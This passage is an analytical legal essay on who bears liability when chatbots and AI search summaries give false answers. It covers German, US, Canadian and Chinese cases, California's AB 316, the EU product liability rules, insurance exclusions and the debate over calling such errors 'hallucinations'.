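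Germany's highest civil court had protected search engines because people could not use the internet without them, and because a search company cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich court found neither reason convincing for Overviews, because the links already make the web usable and Google can compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The court also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The law firm had written nothing about the publisher, so a suit against the firm would have failed.

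The court did not decide *Walters* on the same issue. Section 230, a US statute, protects online services from liability for content that others provide, but OpenAI did not rely on it in its brief.

### Why the links were no defence

Google told the court that users could check an Overview against its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a German press law rule about people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside would correct the impression. An Overview also makes a complete statement, and this one gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

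A provider might respond by placing a warning beside each Overview, like those that Italy's competition authority obtained from chatbot companies. The warning would remove one of the court's reasons, but probably not the more general one, that a speaker does not escape liability merely because the audience could have discovered the truth.

The Munich court also required Google to prove that a factual statement was true if it seriously damaged the publisher's reputation, whereas in *Walters* the claimant had to prove his case. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that unverified reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts, and that Google had turned them into its own statements.

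The injunction therefore covered claims that confused the publisher with other companies, and also claims that it failed to unlock digital content and could not be reached by telephone. The latter may have come from genuine complaints about the publisher. If so, the Overview's fault was repeating a source without checking it, rather than misreading one. The court treated both kinds of claim as Google's statements, although its strongest argument for doing so applied only to claims that no source had made.

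The court treated the accusation that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law usually protects even when it is harsh or unfounded. This opinion lost that protection mainly because it was based on the false connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction.

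Google won on two claims. The statement that the publisher worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to prohibit the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means, because it did not find that statement in either Overview. Very similar words appear at the end of the first Overview, but they describe "a known scam", so the court may have read them as referring to the scheme and not directly to the publisher.

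Google must now keep the other statements out of its Overviews or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It had argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the text had already changed. The court disagreed because the system might produce the statements again and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google said it would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final.

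### German courts do not all agree

Vetrugno groups the Munich judgment with other German decisions that he thinks are converging. In September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a false statement by a chatbot. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for a false Overview, but it dismissed the case because the Overview was not false (PPC Land, 2026). In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

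LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich case, does not fit this pattern. A company from a perfume and cosmetics group complained about AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected the claims because users understand such text as a summary of other websites, not as the search company's own commercial communication.

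The two decisions can be reconciled, at least for now, because one concerned whether a company had used a trademark in its own advertising and the other whether it had made a false accusation. But the courts made different assumptions about what users think they are reading, and a higher court may have to choose between them. Grünecker, a German law firm, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and questions whether putting information into natural language should be enough to make it the provider's own. This objection is strongest when a summary accurately reports its sources, and much weaker for the false connections in the Munich case, which Google's system had added.

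### Whether the word explains the results

| | *Walters* | Hangzhou | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A radio host faced a suit for embezzlement | Details about a university campus | A publisher ran scams with unconnected companies |
| Claimant | The person accused | The chatbot's user | The companies accused |
| Remedy sought | Damages | Compensation of 9,999 yuan | Injunction |
| Fault required | Yes | Yes | No |
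| Warnings | Helped defeat both meaning and fault | Helped show reasonable care | The court saw none in the Overview |
| Complaint before the suit | None | Only to the chatbot | By letter, email and online form |
| Harm | None, as the claimant admitted | None, according to the court | Serious risk to business reputation |
| Result | Provider won | Provider won | Claimants won on most points |

The providers won the two cases in which people discussed hallucinations and lost the one in which the court did not use the word. The table contains several better explanations for this pattern than the choice of word, though the pattern also fits the suspicion that "hallucination" makes a false statement look like a technical mishap for which nobody is to blame.

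The decision in *Walters* rested on three grounds that would all remain if "error" replaced "hallucination" throughout. Riehl did not believe the summary, and Walters had no evidence of carelessness and suffered no loss. The outcome in Hangzhou depended on the choice between fault and strict liability, the provider's precautions and the absence of harm. Calling the accusations hallucinations in the Munich judgment would not have helped Google, because they would still have been untrue and the publisher did not have to prove fault.

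The remedy probably explains more. If the Munich publisher had sued for damages, it would have had to prove fault, and Google could have relied on its general efforts to keep Overviews accurate, much as OpenAI did. The publisher would have answered that Google left similar text online after a specific complaint. If Walters had asked only for an order to stop the statement about him, the court would have had less reason to examine OpenAI's training methods.

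The type of error also mattered in Munich. No source connected the companies, so the court could easily conclude that the statement was Google's. If an Overview had instead accurately repeated a false news story about Brackwell Foods and named the newspaper, the company could sue the newspaper, and the argument about a gap in legal protection would no longer apply. A court might still hold Google responsible for presenting the story as fact, but would have to rely more on the Overview's wording and structure. "Source error" is therefore a more useful term than "hallucination" in a case like this, because it directs attention to how the summary compares with its sources.

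The courts also drew different conclusions from the unpredictability of AI output. In Hangzhou, it helped excuse a past error, because it made Liang's reliance on the offer unreasonable and helped show that the chatbot was not a product. In Munich, it supported an order against Google about future errors, because the company could not rule out that the accusations would return.

### When knowing about errors counts against the provider

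A provider that warns of hallucinations also admits that it knows about them. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. The court replied that treating this as negligence would amount to strict liability, making a provider liable for every error "no matter the care it took" (quoted by Goldman).

That is a good answer to the argument in its general form. Every newspaper knows that it will print some mistakes, and that knowledge alone does not make each mistake negligent. The argument is stronger when the provider knows about a particular kind of error. Suppose a provider knows that 2% of its chatbot's answers are false overall, but that 60% are false when a user asks for a summary of a page that the software failed to open. The overall rate gives the provider little reason to doubt any one answer, but it knows that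 a summary of an unopened page is more likely to be false than true. Before displaying the reply, the software can also detect that the page did not open.

A single hallucination rate would hide this difference. Separate records would help the provider fix the problem, but they would give a claimant better evidence that the provider knew of the risk and could have acted. The provider's lawyers might therefore prefer a single rate even when its engineers want separate records.

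Knowledge of this kind would help to prove negligence more readily than actual malice, because a public figure has to show what the defendant knew or suspected about the particular statement. OpenAI stressed that Walters could not show that any employee knew of the output before Riehl saw it, and the same will be true of almost every chatbot answer. Goldman reads the judgment as implying that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice altogether. That reading goes too far if the claimant has already complained about the same falsehood, because general efforts to reduce errors do not show that the company was unaware of a specific one.

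A complaint also changes a provider's legal position in Germany. The Munich court considered whether a provider's duty to check might begin only when someone reports a statement. It did not have to decide, because Google had received two complaints and had not compared the Overview with its sources. The court rejected Google's argument that the duty should cover only obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may have more practical effect than the ruling on whose statement it was. A company that receives thousands of complaints would have to investigate them, including some from businesses that want to suppress accurate criticism.

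### Suits that could test these arguments

Two American suits against Google have stronger facts than *Walters*. In one, filed in 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued over search results, including an AI Overview, that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general had sued it over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. The error resembles the one in Munich, and Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of it. If it proves that, it will have the financial loss that Walters lacked. Its customers also had no inside knowledge to make them disbelieve the answer.

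Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false AI-generated claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record, according to the law firm Benesch. He says he complained to Google before suing, which would make it easier to argue that the company knew about the false claims. Google has responded that hallucinations are a well-known problem with language models, and that it discloses them and works to reduce them. Its defence relies on general knowledge of the problem, while Starbuck relies on what he says Google knew about theLLM's claims about him. No court had ruled on the merits of either suit by the end of 2025.

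Other cases have ended without a judgment that could guide later courts. Starbuck had also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of a convicted man with a similar name. A federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. Like the Munich and Wolf River cases, Battle's involved true information about one party attached to another. Such errors are easier to show than invented statements because the claimant can point to the page the information came from.

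### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the Hangzhou court classified a chatbot as a service. The directive imposes strict liability, but only for certain kinds of harm, and most of the people and companies in the cases above would not qualify.

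| Harm | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | A medical AI device recommends a dangerous dose |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | A patient develops a diagnosed disorder because of a defective therapy app |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes | A home-control system causes a fire |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses it for professional purposes | An AI agent deletes a family's photographs |
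| Purely financial loss | No | Brackwell Foods loses a contract |
| Damage to reputation | No | A chatbot falsely accuses Anna Brackwell of fraud |

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so Brackwell Foods could not use it even if a defective system destroyed its warehouse. Walters and the Munich publisher would have to rely on national defamation or personality law, as they did. Where the directive covers the harm, national law decides whether the victim can also recover for non-financial losses such as pain.

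Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a false answer does not automatically make an AI system defective. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its presentation and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's introductory text explains that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that answers may be wrong would help a provider less than it did in *Walters*. Providers also cannot exclude this liability by contract.

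Proving a defect and its effects is hard when the evidence is inside a provider's systems. Courts can therefore order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The hardest case is a chatbot whose false advice leads someone to injure themselves. The introductory text of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court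 held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is information in the same sense. The injured user would reply that the software that generated the answer is a product, and that the defect is in the software. The user's argument is stronger where the provider sells the system for medical advice and its design predictably produces dangerous answers than where a general chatbot makes an isolated mistake. The directive does not define the boundary between these cases.

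## Liability of businesses that deploy chatbots

Most companies with a chatbot on their website did not build the language model behind it. When the chatbot misinforms a customer, the customer usually complains to the company that runs the website, known as the deployer. Two deployers have argued that they were not responsible for what their chatbots wrote. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024, and a German court rejected it in 2026. A California statute now bars one version of the defence.

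The defence would work only if the chatbot were an independent third party, like a stranger who gives a passenger bad advice at the airport. Comparing it to an employee would not help, because a company is normally liable for what its employees tell customers at work. A chatbot also has no money, so if it alone were responsible, the customer would bear the loss.

### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

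In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week and later sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

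In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.

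The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. By the decision's own figures for fares, charges and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88, so two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage but did not produce them, so the case does not settle whether a contract term could have protected it. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

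Nobody established why the chatbot stated a false policy, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A language model might have generated the policy, or an employee might have written a scripted answer that was out of date. A scripted answer is quite plausible, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The decision does not use the word "hallucination". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) defines hallucination and confabulation as two different errors and calls the false policy a confabulation, but discusses the case under a heading about hallucinations.

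### The clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles

The German company Aesthetify offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, neither of whom has completed specialist training. In April 2025, someone asked the company's chatbot three questions about the doctors' qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

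A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued Aesthetify under Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition. The Act prohibits misleading commercial practices, including false information about a business's qualifications, that could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the errors. It also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts. Both sides agreed that those texts contained no false titles.

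The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic, Aesthetify, in May 2026. It held that a company's conduct includes what it does through technical tools. It relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered software that assembled contracts from users' answers without human involvement, and treated the documents as the company's own commercial act. The Hamm court found that Aesthetify had enough control over its chatbot because the problem had been so easy to fix. After the association's warning letter, the clinic had someone add an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter to remove that word from answers. The clinic was also responsible for its contractor.

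The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules it preferred, which require a business to take reasonable steps against violations by others. Someone considering a cosmetic procedure will obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the clinic should have expected the question and the risk that the chatbot would "hallucinate" an answer. The word counted against the clinic because the court used it for a known risk that the clinic could have prevented before launch. The court did not decide whether a leading question would change the result, because these questions were neutral.

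Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The court found no evidence that this is generally known and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It reasoned that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them. In *Walters*, by contrast, the reader's knowledge that ChatGPT could be wrong helped OpenAI.

The clinic's website had at some point advertised that doctors it employed held a genuine title in plastic surgery. The chatbot may have attached that title to the directors, which would be a source error, while the two nonexistent titles look more like guesses. The court did not need to distinguish between these errors to prohibit all three statements. It set a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation and ordered the clinic to pay €260 for the warning letter. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal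 Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. That fits the Hamm injunction, since the court's main reasoning did not depend on carelessness. *Moffatt* formally required carelessness, but Rivers found it without any evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. A company that could show thorough testing might do better before another tribunal. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026.

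### What California's AB 316 rules out

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to both providers and deployers. It does not mention hallucination or distinguish between types of error. The governor signed the bill that added the section in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. When the legislature was considering the bill, no defendant was known to have won with this defence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which cites the Air Canada case as a failed attempt.

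Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* records amendments in September 2025 to clarify this, and the final text preserves other defences. Suppose a California shop's chatbot gives a customer a false refund rule:

| What the shop argues | Does AB 316 allow it? |
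|---|---|
| The chatbot made up the rule on its own, so the shop is not responsible | No |
| The customer had already bought the goods before asking | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected the chatbot to get this question wrong | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The supplier knew about the fault and did not tell the shop | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |

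Comparative fault divides responsibility among those who contributed to the harm. The statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", so the shop can blame its supplier but presumably not the software itself. The customer must still prove every element of the claim.

A deployer might argue that it could not have foreseen a particular false answer because language models are unpredictable. If courts accepted this foreseeability argument, they would in effect restore the prohibited autonomy defence. The Hamm court avoided this problem by asking whether the deployer should have expected the question, not whether it could have predicted the exact words of the answer.

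### Recovering the money from a supplier

A deployer that has compensated a customer may want to recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. Often there are at least two suppliers, the provider of the language model and a contractor that connects the model to the deployer's web pages and writes the model's instructions. Even if the deployer is liable to customers for its contractor's work, it can normally still make its own claim against the contractor.

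A business that deploys a chatbot can usually recover little from the model provider under the provider's standard business terms. Providers commonly supply the service "as is", make no promise that the output is accurate and require the customer to evaluate it. They also tend to cap their liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. Where a provider promises to cover its customers' legal costs, it typically does so for copyright and other intellectual property claims, not for false answers. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Some countries also limit what standard terms can exclude, such as Germany, where they generally cannot exclude liability for gross negligence.

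The instruction to check output makes sense when an employee uses a model to draft a letter or a lawyer uses one to draft a court filing. It works poorly for a customer service chatbot, because no employee sees the answer before the customer does. The deployer can only test likely questions in advance, filter the answers and review the records afterwards.

### One wrong refund rule with two causes

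Suppose Brackwell Foods sells gift hampers online. It cut its refund limit from 30 days to 14 but left an old help page online. The current page reads "Refunds within 14 days, exchanges within 30." The company's chatbot searches these pages and passes what it finds to a language model. The chatbot answers 1,000 questions about refunds, and 100 of its answers wrongly give the limit as 30 days. Each wrong answer costs the company $50 to put right.

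| What the search returned | Wrong answers | Cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old page | 60 | $3,000 | Brackwell Foods left a false page online, and the model reported it accurately |
| Only the current page | 30 | $1,500 | The model confused refunds with exchanges |
| Both pages | 10 | $500 | Brackwell Foods left the old page online, and the model followed it without mentioning the conflict |

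Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, Brackwell Foods owes the full $5,000 to customers who relied on the answer, whatever the cause. The cause does affect what the company can recover from the model's provider. It has no good claim for the first $3,000, because a perfect reader would have given the same answer. It has an arguable claim for the next $1,500, and each side can blame the other for the last $500.

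Even a misread page may not be the provider's fault. The contractor's software might have cut the page into pieces, so that the model received only the words "within 30". Brackwell Foods might have chosen a cheap model unsuited to the task, or never tested a question about refunds. To find out, the company would need records of the search results, the model's instructions and the version of the model that answered. Aesthetify's argument that nobody could identify the cause failed against a consumer association. The same argument would undermine a deployer's claim against a supplier, because the deployer would have to prove that the supplier caused the loss.

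The contract's definition of accuracy can also decide the claim. Suppose the provider had promised that 95% of answers would be accurate. If an accurate answer is one that matches the company's real refund rule, 900 of the 1,000 answers (90%) were accurate, and the provider broke its promise. If it is one that matches the pages the model received, the 70 answers that followed the old page also count, which raises the rate to 97%, and the provider kept its promise. So $2,000 could depend on which definition the contract uses. Researchers disagree in the same way about whether a hallucination is a false statement or a departure from the source.

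A liability cap might make the claim pointless anyway. If Brackwell Foods pays $100 a month for the model and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, Brackwell can recover at most $1,200, before paying a lawyer.

### Insurance exclusions for generative AI

A deployer that can't recover from its suppliers may turn to its insurer. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they might cover a loss it caused because nothing excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some are now withdrawing it.

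In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage covered by a separate policy section on products and completed work. All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

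The definition describes a technology, regardless of whether or why its output is wrong. Suppose an outdated page on Brackwell Foods' website omits hazelnuts from a list of ingredients. If a customer reads the page and has an allergic reaction, the company's general liability policy may cover the claim. If the chatbot accurately repeats the page to another customer who then has a reaction, the insurer could refuse to pay if the policy contains the ISO exclusion, even though a person made the mistake. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

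A false refund promise causes purely financial loss, so a general liability policy would probably not cover it. A business would be more likely to claim under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for policies covering company directors. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text of the exclusion, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI, including those over promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

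Berkley defines AI as "any machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A chatbot that only displays scripted answers might fall outside that definition. In a case like *Moffatt*, the insurer and the airline could therefore dispute how the chatbot worked, a question the tribunal did not need to answer. The Insurer (2025) found one exclusion with an even less useful definition of AI, "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

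It is unclear how many businesses these exclusions affect. The co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO wording immediately. But Joe Lam, who helped write it, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many had adopted it (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). At that point there was also no leading case on how courts would read the exclusions.

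### Policies that cover chatbot errors

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. One of the first products came from Armilla, a start-up whose policies are underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a *Financial Times* report reprinted by Armilla, explains that the policy paid only if the AI performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if it fell from 95% correct answers to 85%. A single mistake was not enough. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. But a chatbot that stays at 95% still gives 50 wrong answers to every 1,000 questions, and if Moffatt's was one of those, the policy would not have paid.

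This condition would also cause trouble for Brackwell Foods. If its chatbot was 95% accurate before the refund rule changed, its accuracy has since fallen to 90%. The company could say that the chatbot has deteriorated. The insurer could reply that the model reads pages as well as before, and that the company's outdated page caused most of the errors.

Armilla has since widened its policy. One category of coverage now includes financial loss from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance", according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026). Drift means a decline in performance over time. In its account of the 2025 policy, Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* described hallucinations as "false or misleading outputs". That description fits a chatbot that accurately repeats an old page as well as one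 that misreads the current page.

Testudo planned a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but not for the developers. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists the policy's headings, which are mostly organized by type of harm.

| Wording | Key terms | Does it separate types of error? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO exclusions | "Generative artificial intelligence" | No, the cause of the error is irrelevant |
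| Berkley exclusion | "Artificial Intelligence", including promises by chatbots | No, it lists activities and kinds of claim |
| Armilla policy, 2026 | "Hallucination, inaccuracies, drift" | Partly: these share a heading, while agents' wrong decisions and misuse of tools have another |
| Testudo policy | "Generative AI errors" | No, it separates financial loss from defamation, injury, property damage and data disclosure |

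Sorting by harm makes sense for an insurer because the size of a claim depends on what the customer lost. It also fits how insurance disputes usually work. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* points out that cover normally depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. A deployer should therefore gain little from calling an error a hallucination, unless its policy uses that word.

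The cause of a wrong answer can still affect cover through a policy's conditions. Ryan Specialty's *Why AI Hallucinates, and Why That's Now an Insurable Event* lists common requirements in specialist AI policies. The business must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, leave the provider's safety features in place and avoid unapproved retraining or fine-tuning. If Brackwell Foods fine-tuned its model without the insurer's approval to stop it confusing refunds with exchanges, it could lose cover for the next wrong answer.

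## Whether the metaphor changes whom people blame

Critics complain that the word "hallucination" merges different errors, such as an invented court case and a misread web page. They also complain that it describes a product as if it had a mind, which may lead people to blame the software, or nobody, for a mistake that a company could have prevented. Addressing one complaint does not always address the other. Kim and colleagues divided the errors into types but kept the word, so their scheme still borrows its language from psychology. A newspaper that wrote "error" instead would avoid the psychological term but merge even more kinds of mistake.

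### How a word could move the blame

The second complaint is based on how a language model's errors differ from human hallucinations. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyes normally give him reliable information about the world, but this time they fail. A language model has no eyes, and it generates true and false sentences by the same process, so the three philosophers think it is misleading to describe the false ones as lapses of perception.

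If people do picture a lapse of perception, the error starts to look like something that happened to the chatbot. Pearson argues that the word implies chatbots can generally report reality and that false output is an exception. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute, objects that the word credits the model with "a default mode of operating rationally". He compares chatbots to economic forecasting models, whose users expect errors and allow for them.

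The word "hallucination" draws attention away from the people who built or deployed the system. Tshilidzi Marwala writes in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook", because it makes a predictable failure look like a human quirk. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same argument to legislation. A statute that says an AI system "makes" a decision can obscure who chose the training data and who decided to act on the output. Lawmakers could specify which contractor runs the face-matching program and under what thresholds, instead of writing "AI verifies identity".

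News coverage of xAI's chatbot Grok shows how blame might shift even without the word "hallucination". Major outlets reported that Grok had apologised over images it had generated. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI*, the text was the chatbot's response to a user who asked for a "heartfelt apology", not a company statement. Readers could easily have concluded that someone had accepted responsibility.

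Some critics suspect the industry of choosing the word because it shifts blame. The writer Naomi Klein argued that AI's promoters had settled on a term that lets them admit their machines' errors while feeding the industry's favourite myth. Pearson shares Klein's distrust but denies that the word's usefulness to marketers explains its origin, since computer scientists adopted it decades before companies sold chatbots. The word could still shift blame today, whatever those scientists intended.

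### The case for leaving the word alone

One reply is that "hallucination" is now a dead metaphor, an expression people use without thinking of its original meaning, like "virus" for computers. On this view, "chatbots hallucinate" tells people that a fluent answer may be false, and replacing the phrase would discard a warning that many of them already understand. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the word in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, but they accept that few if any writers mean it literally. However, someone who has just started using a chatbot may still think of the original meaning, even if engineers don't.

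In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison shows little patience with the debate over terminology and argues that the most direct harm comes from people trusting chatbots for facts. Willison thinks the warning "ChatGPT will lie to you" protects them better than an explanation of why "lie", "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are all inaccurate. This is a good argument about warnings, but it has less force once an error has done harm, because the victim already knows the answer was false and wants to know who is responsible.

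Pantsar and Fabry think the replacements critics favour are no better than "hallucination". They treat a metaphor as a mapping from something familiar to something less familiar, and describe three ways it can fail. The two things may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that some snakes can kill. There may be no workable way to match their parts, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar thing may be obscure, as in "life is hell". Their 2024 preprint concludes that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all fail to explain chatbot mistakes. In the version *Synthese* published in 2026, they focus on hallucinating and bullshitting, and ask what anyone would lose by giving up such metaphors altogether.

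Plain language doesn't necessarily return responsibility to the developer. Pantsar and Fabry suggest calling the mistakes "issues", because a system designed to be right most of the time will inevitably make some. They also want users to share responsibility for dealing with them. Marwala wants plainer language for nearly the opposite reason, to keep attention on the company's data and design.

### What the substitutes imply

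Suppose a chatbot falsely reports that a regulator fined Brackwell Foods. Each of the proposed words gives a different impression of what went wrong:

| Word | What it implies about knowledge | What it implies about intent | Whom it seems to hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The chatbot usually perceives the truth | None | Nobody, or the chatbot |
| Confabulation | The chatbot has a gap in its memory and believes what fills it | None | Nobody, or the chatbot |
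| Lie | The chatbot knows there was no fine | To deceive | The chatbot |
| Bullshit | The truth played no part in the answer | Indifference to truth, and in a stronger sense an attempt to hide it | The chatbot, or whoever built a "bullshit machine" |
| Fabrication | The content is invented | Often deceit | Whoever invented it |
| Error | Nothing in particular | None | Open |

"Bullshit" is the most accusing of the terms that don't require the chatbot to know the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. They argue that it fits a program that cannot care about anything. But in Scientific American they also apply it to a chatbot's true statements, so it can't distinguish the false sentence about the fine from a true one, and a "bullshit rate" would always be 100%. Their account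 also fits current products less well than the ChatGPT of 2023, since many chatbots now search for sources before they answer.

Marwala proposes replacing "hallucination" with "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" or "factual inconsistency". "Model confabulation" still uses a psychiatric term. "Factual inconsistency" doesn't, but it sounds rather mild for a false accusation of fraud.

Fayyad would write that "the model made an error". This no longer implies that the model perceives things, but the model is still the subject and the company isn't mentioned. "The bank's chatbot hallucinated a fine" keeps the metaphor but names the deployer. Changing who appears in the sentence may therefore affect blame more than replacing the word "hallucination".

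### Experiments on human-like wording

None of the experiments described here compared "hallucination" with another word. Some varied human-like language more generally, and others measured blame without varying the language, so each tested only part of the argument.

In earlier research, readers blamed a woman more for a fire, and held her more liable for the damage, if the text read "she toppled the candle" instead of "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025) built on this in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, making a similar change to a story about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional chatbot that recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the human-like version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.",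 which a company had designed.

The final sample of 122 students separately rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100. The company's average was 72 in the human-like version and 69 in the other, and the AI's was 50 and 49. But in a statistical model that accounted for participants' experience with AI, the human-like version reduced the company's responsibility and, among people with little experience, increased the AI's. Since the company's raw average moved slightly in the opposite direction, this is weak evidence that the wording protected the company. The human-like version used almost exactly the phrase that Fayyad recommends, so if the effect is real, switching from "hallucinated" to "made an error" might not remove it.

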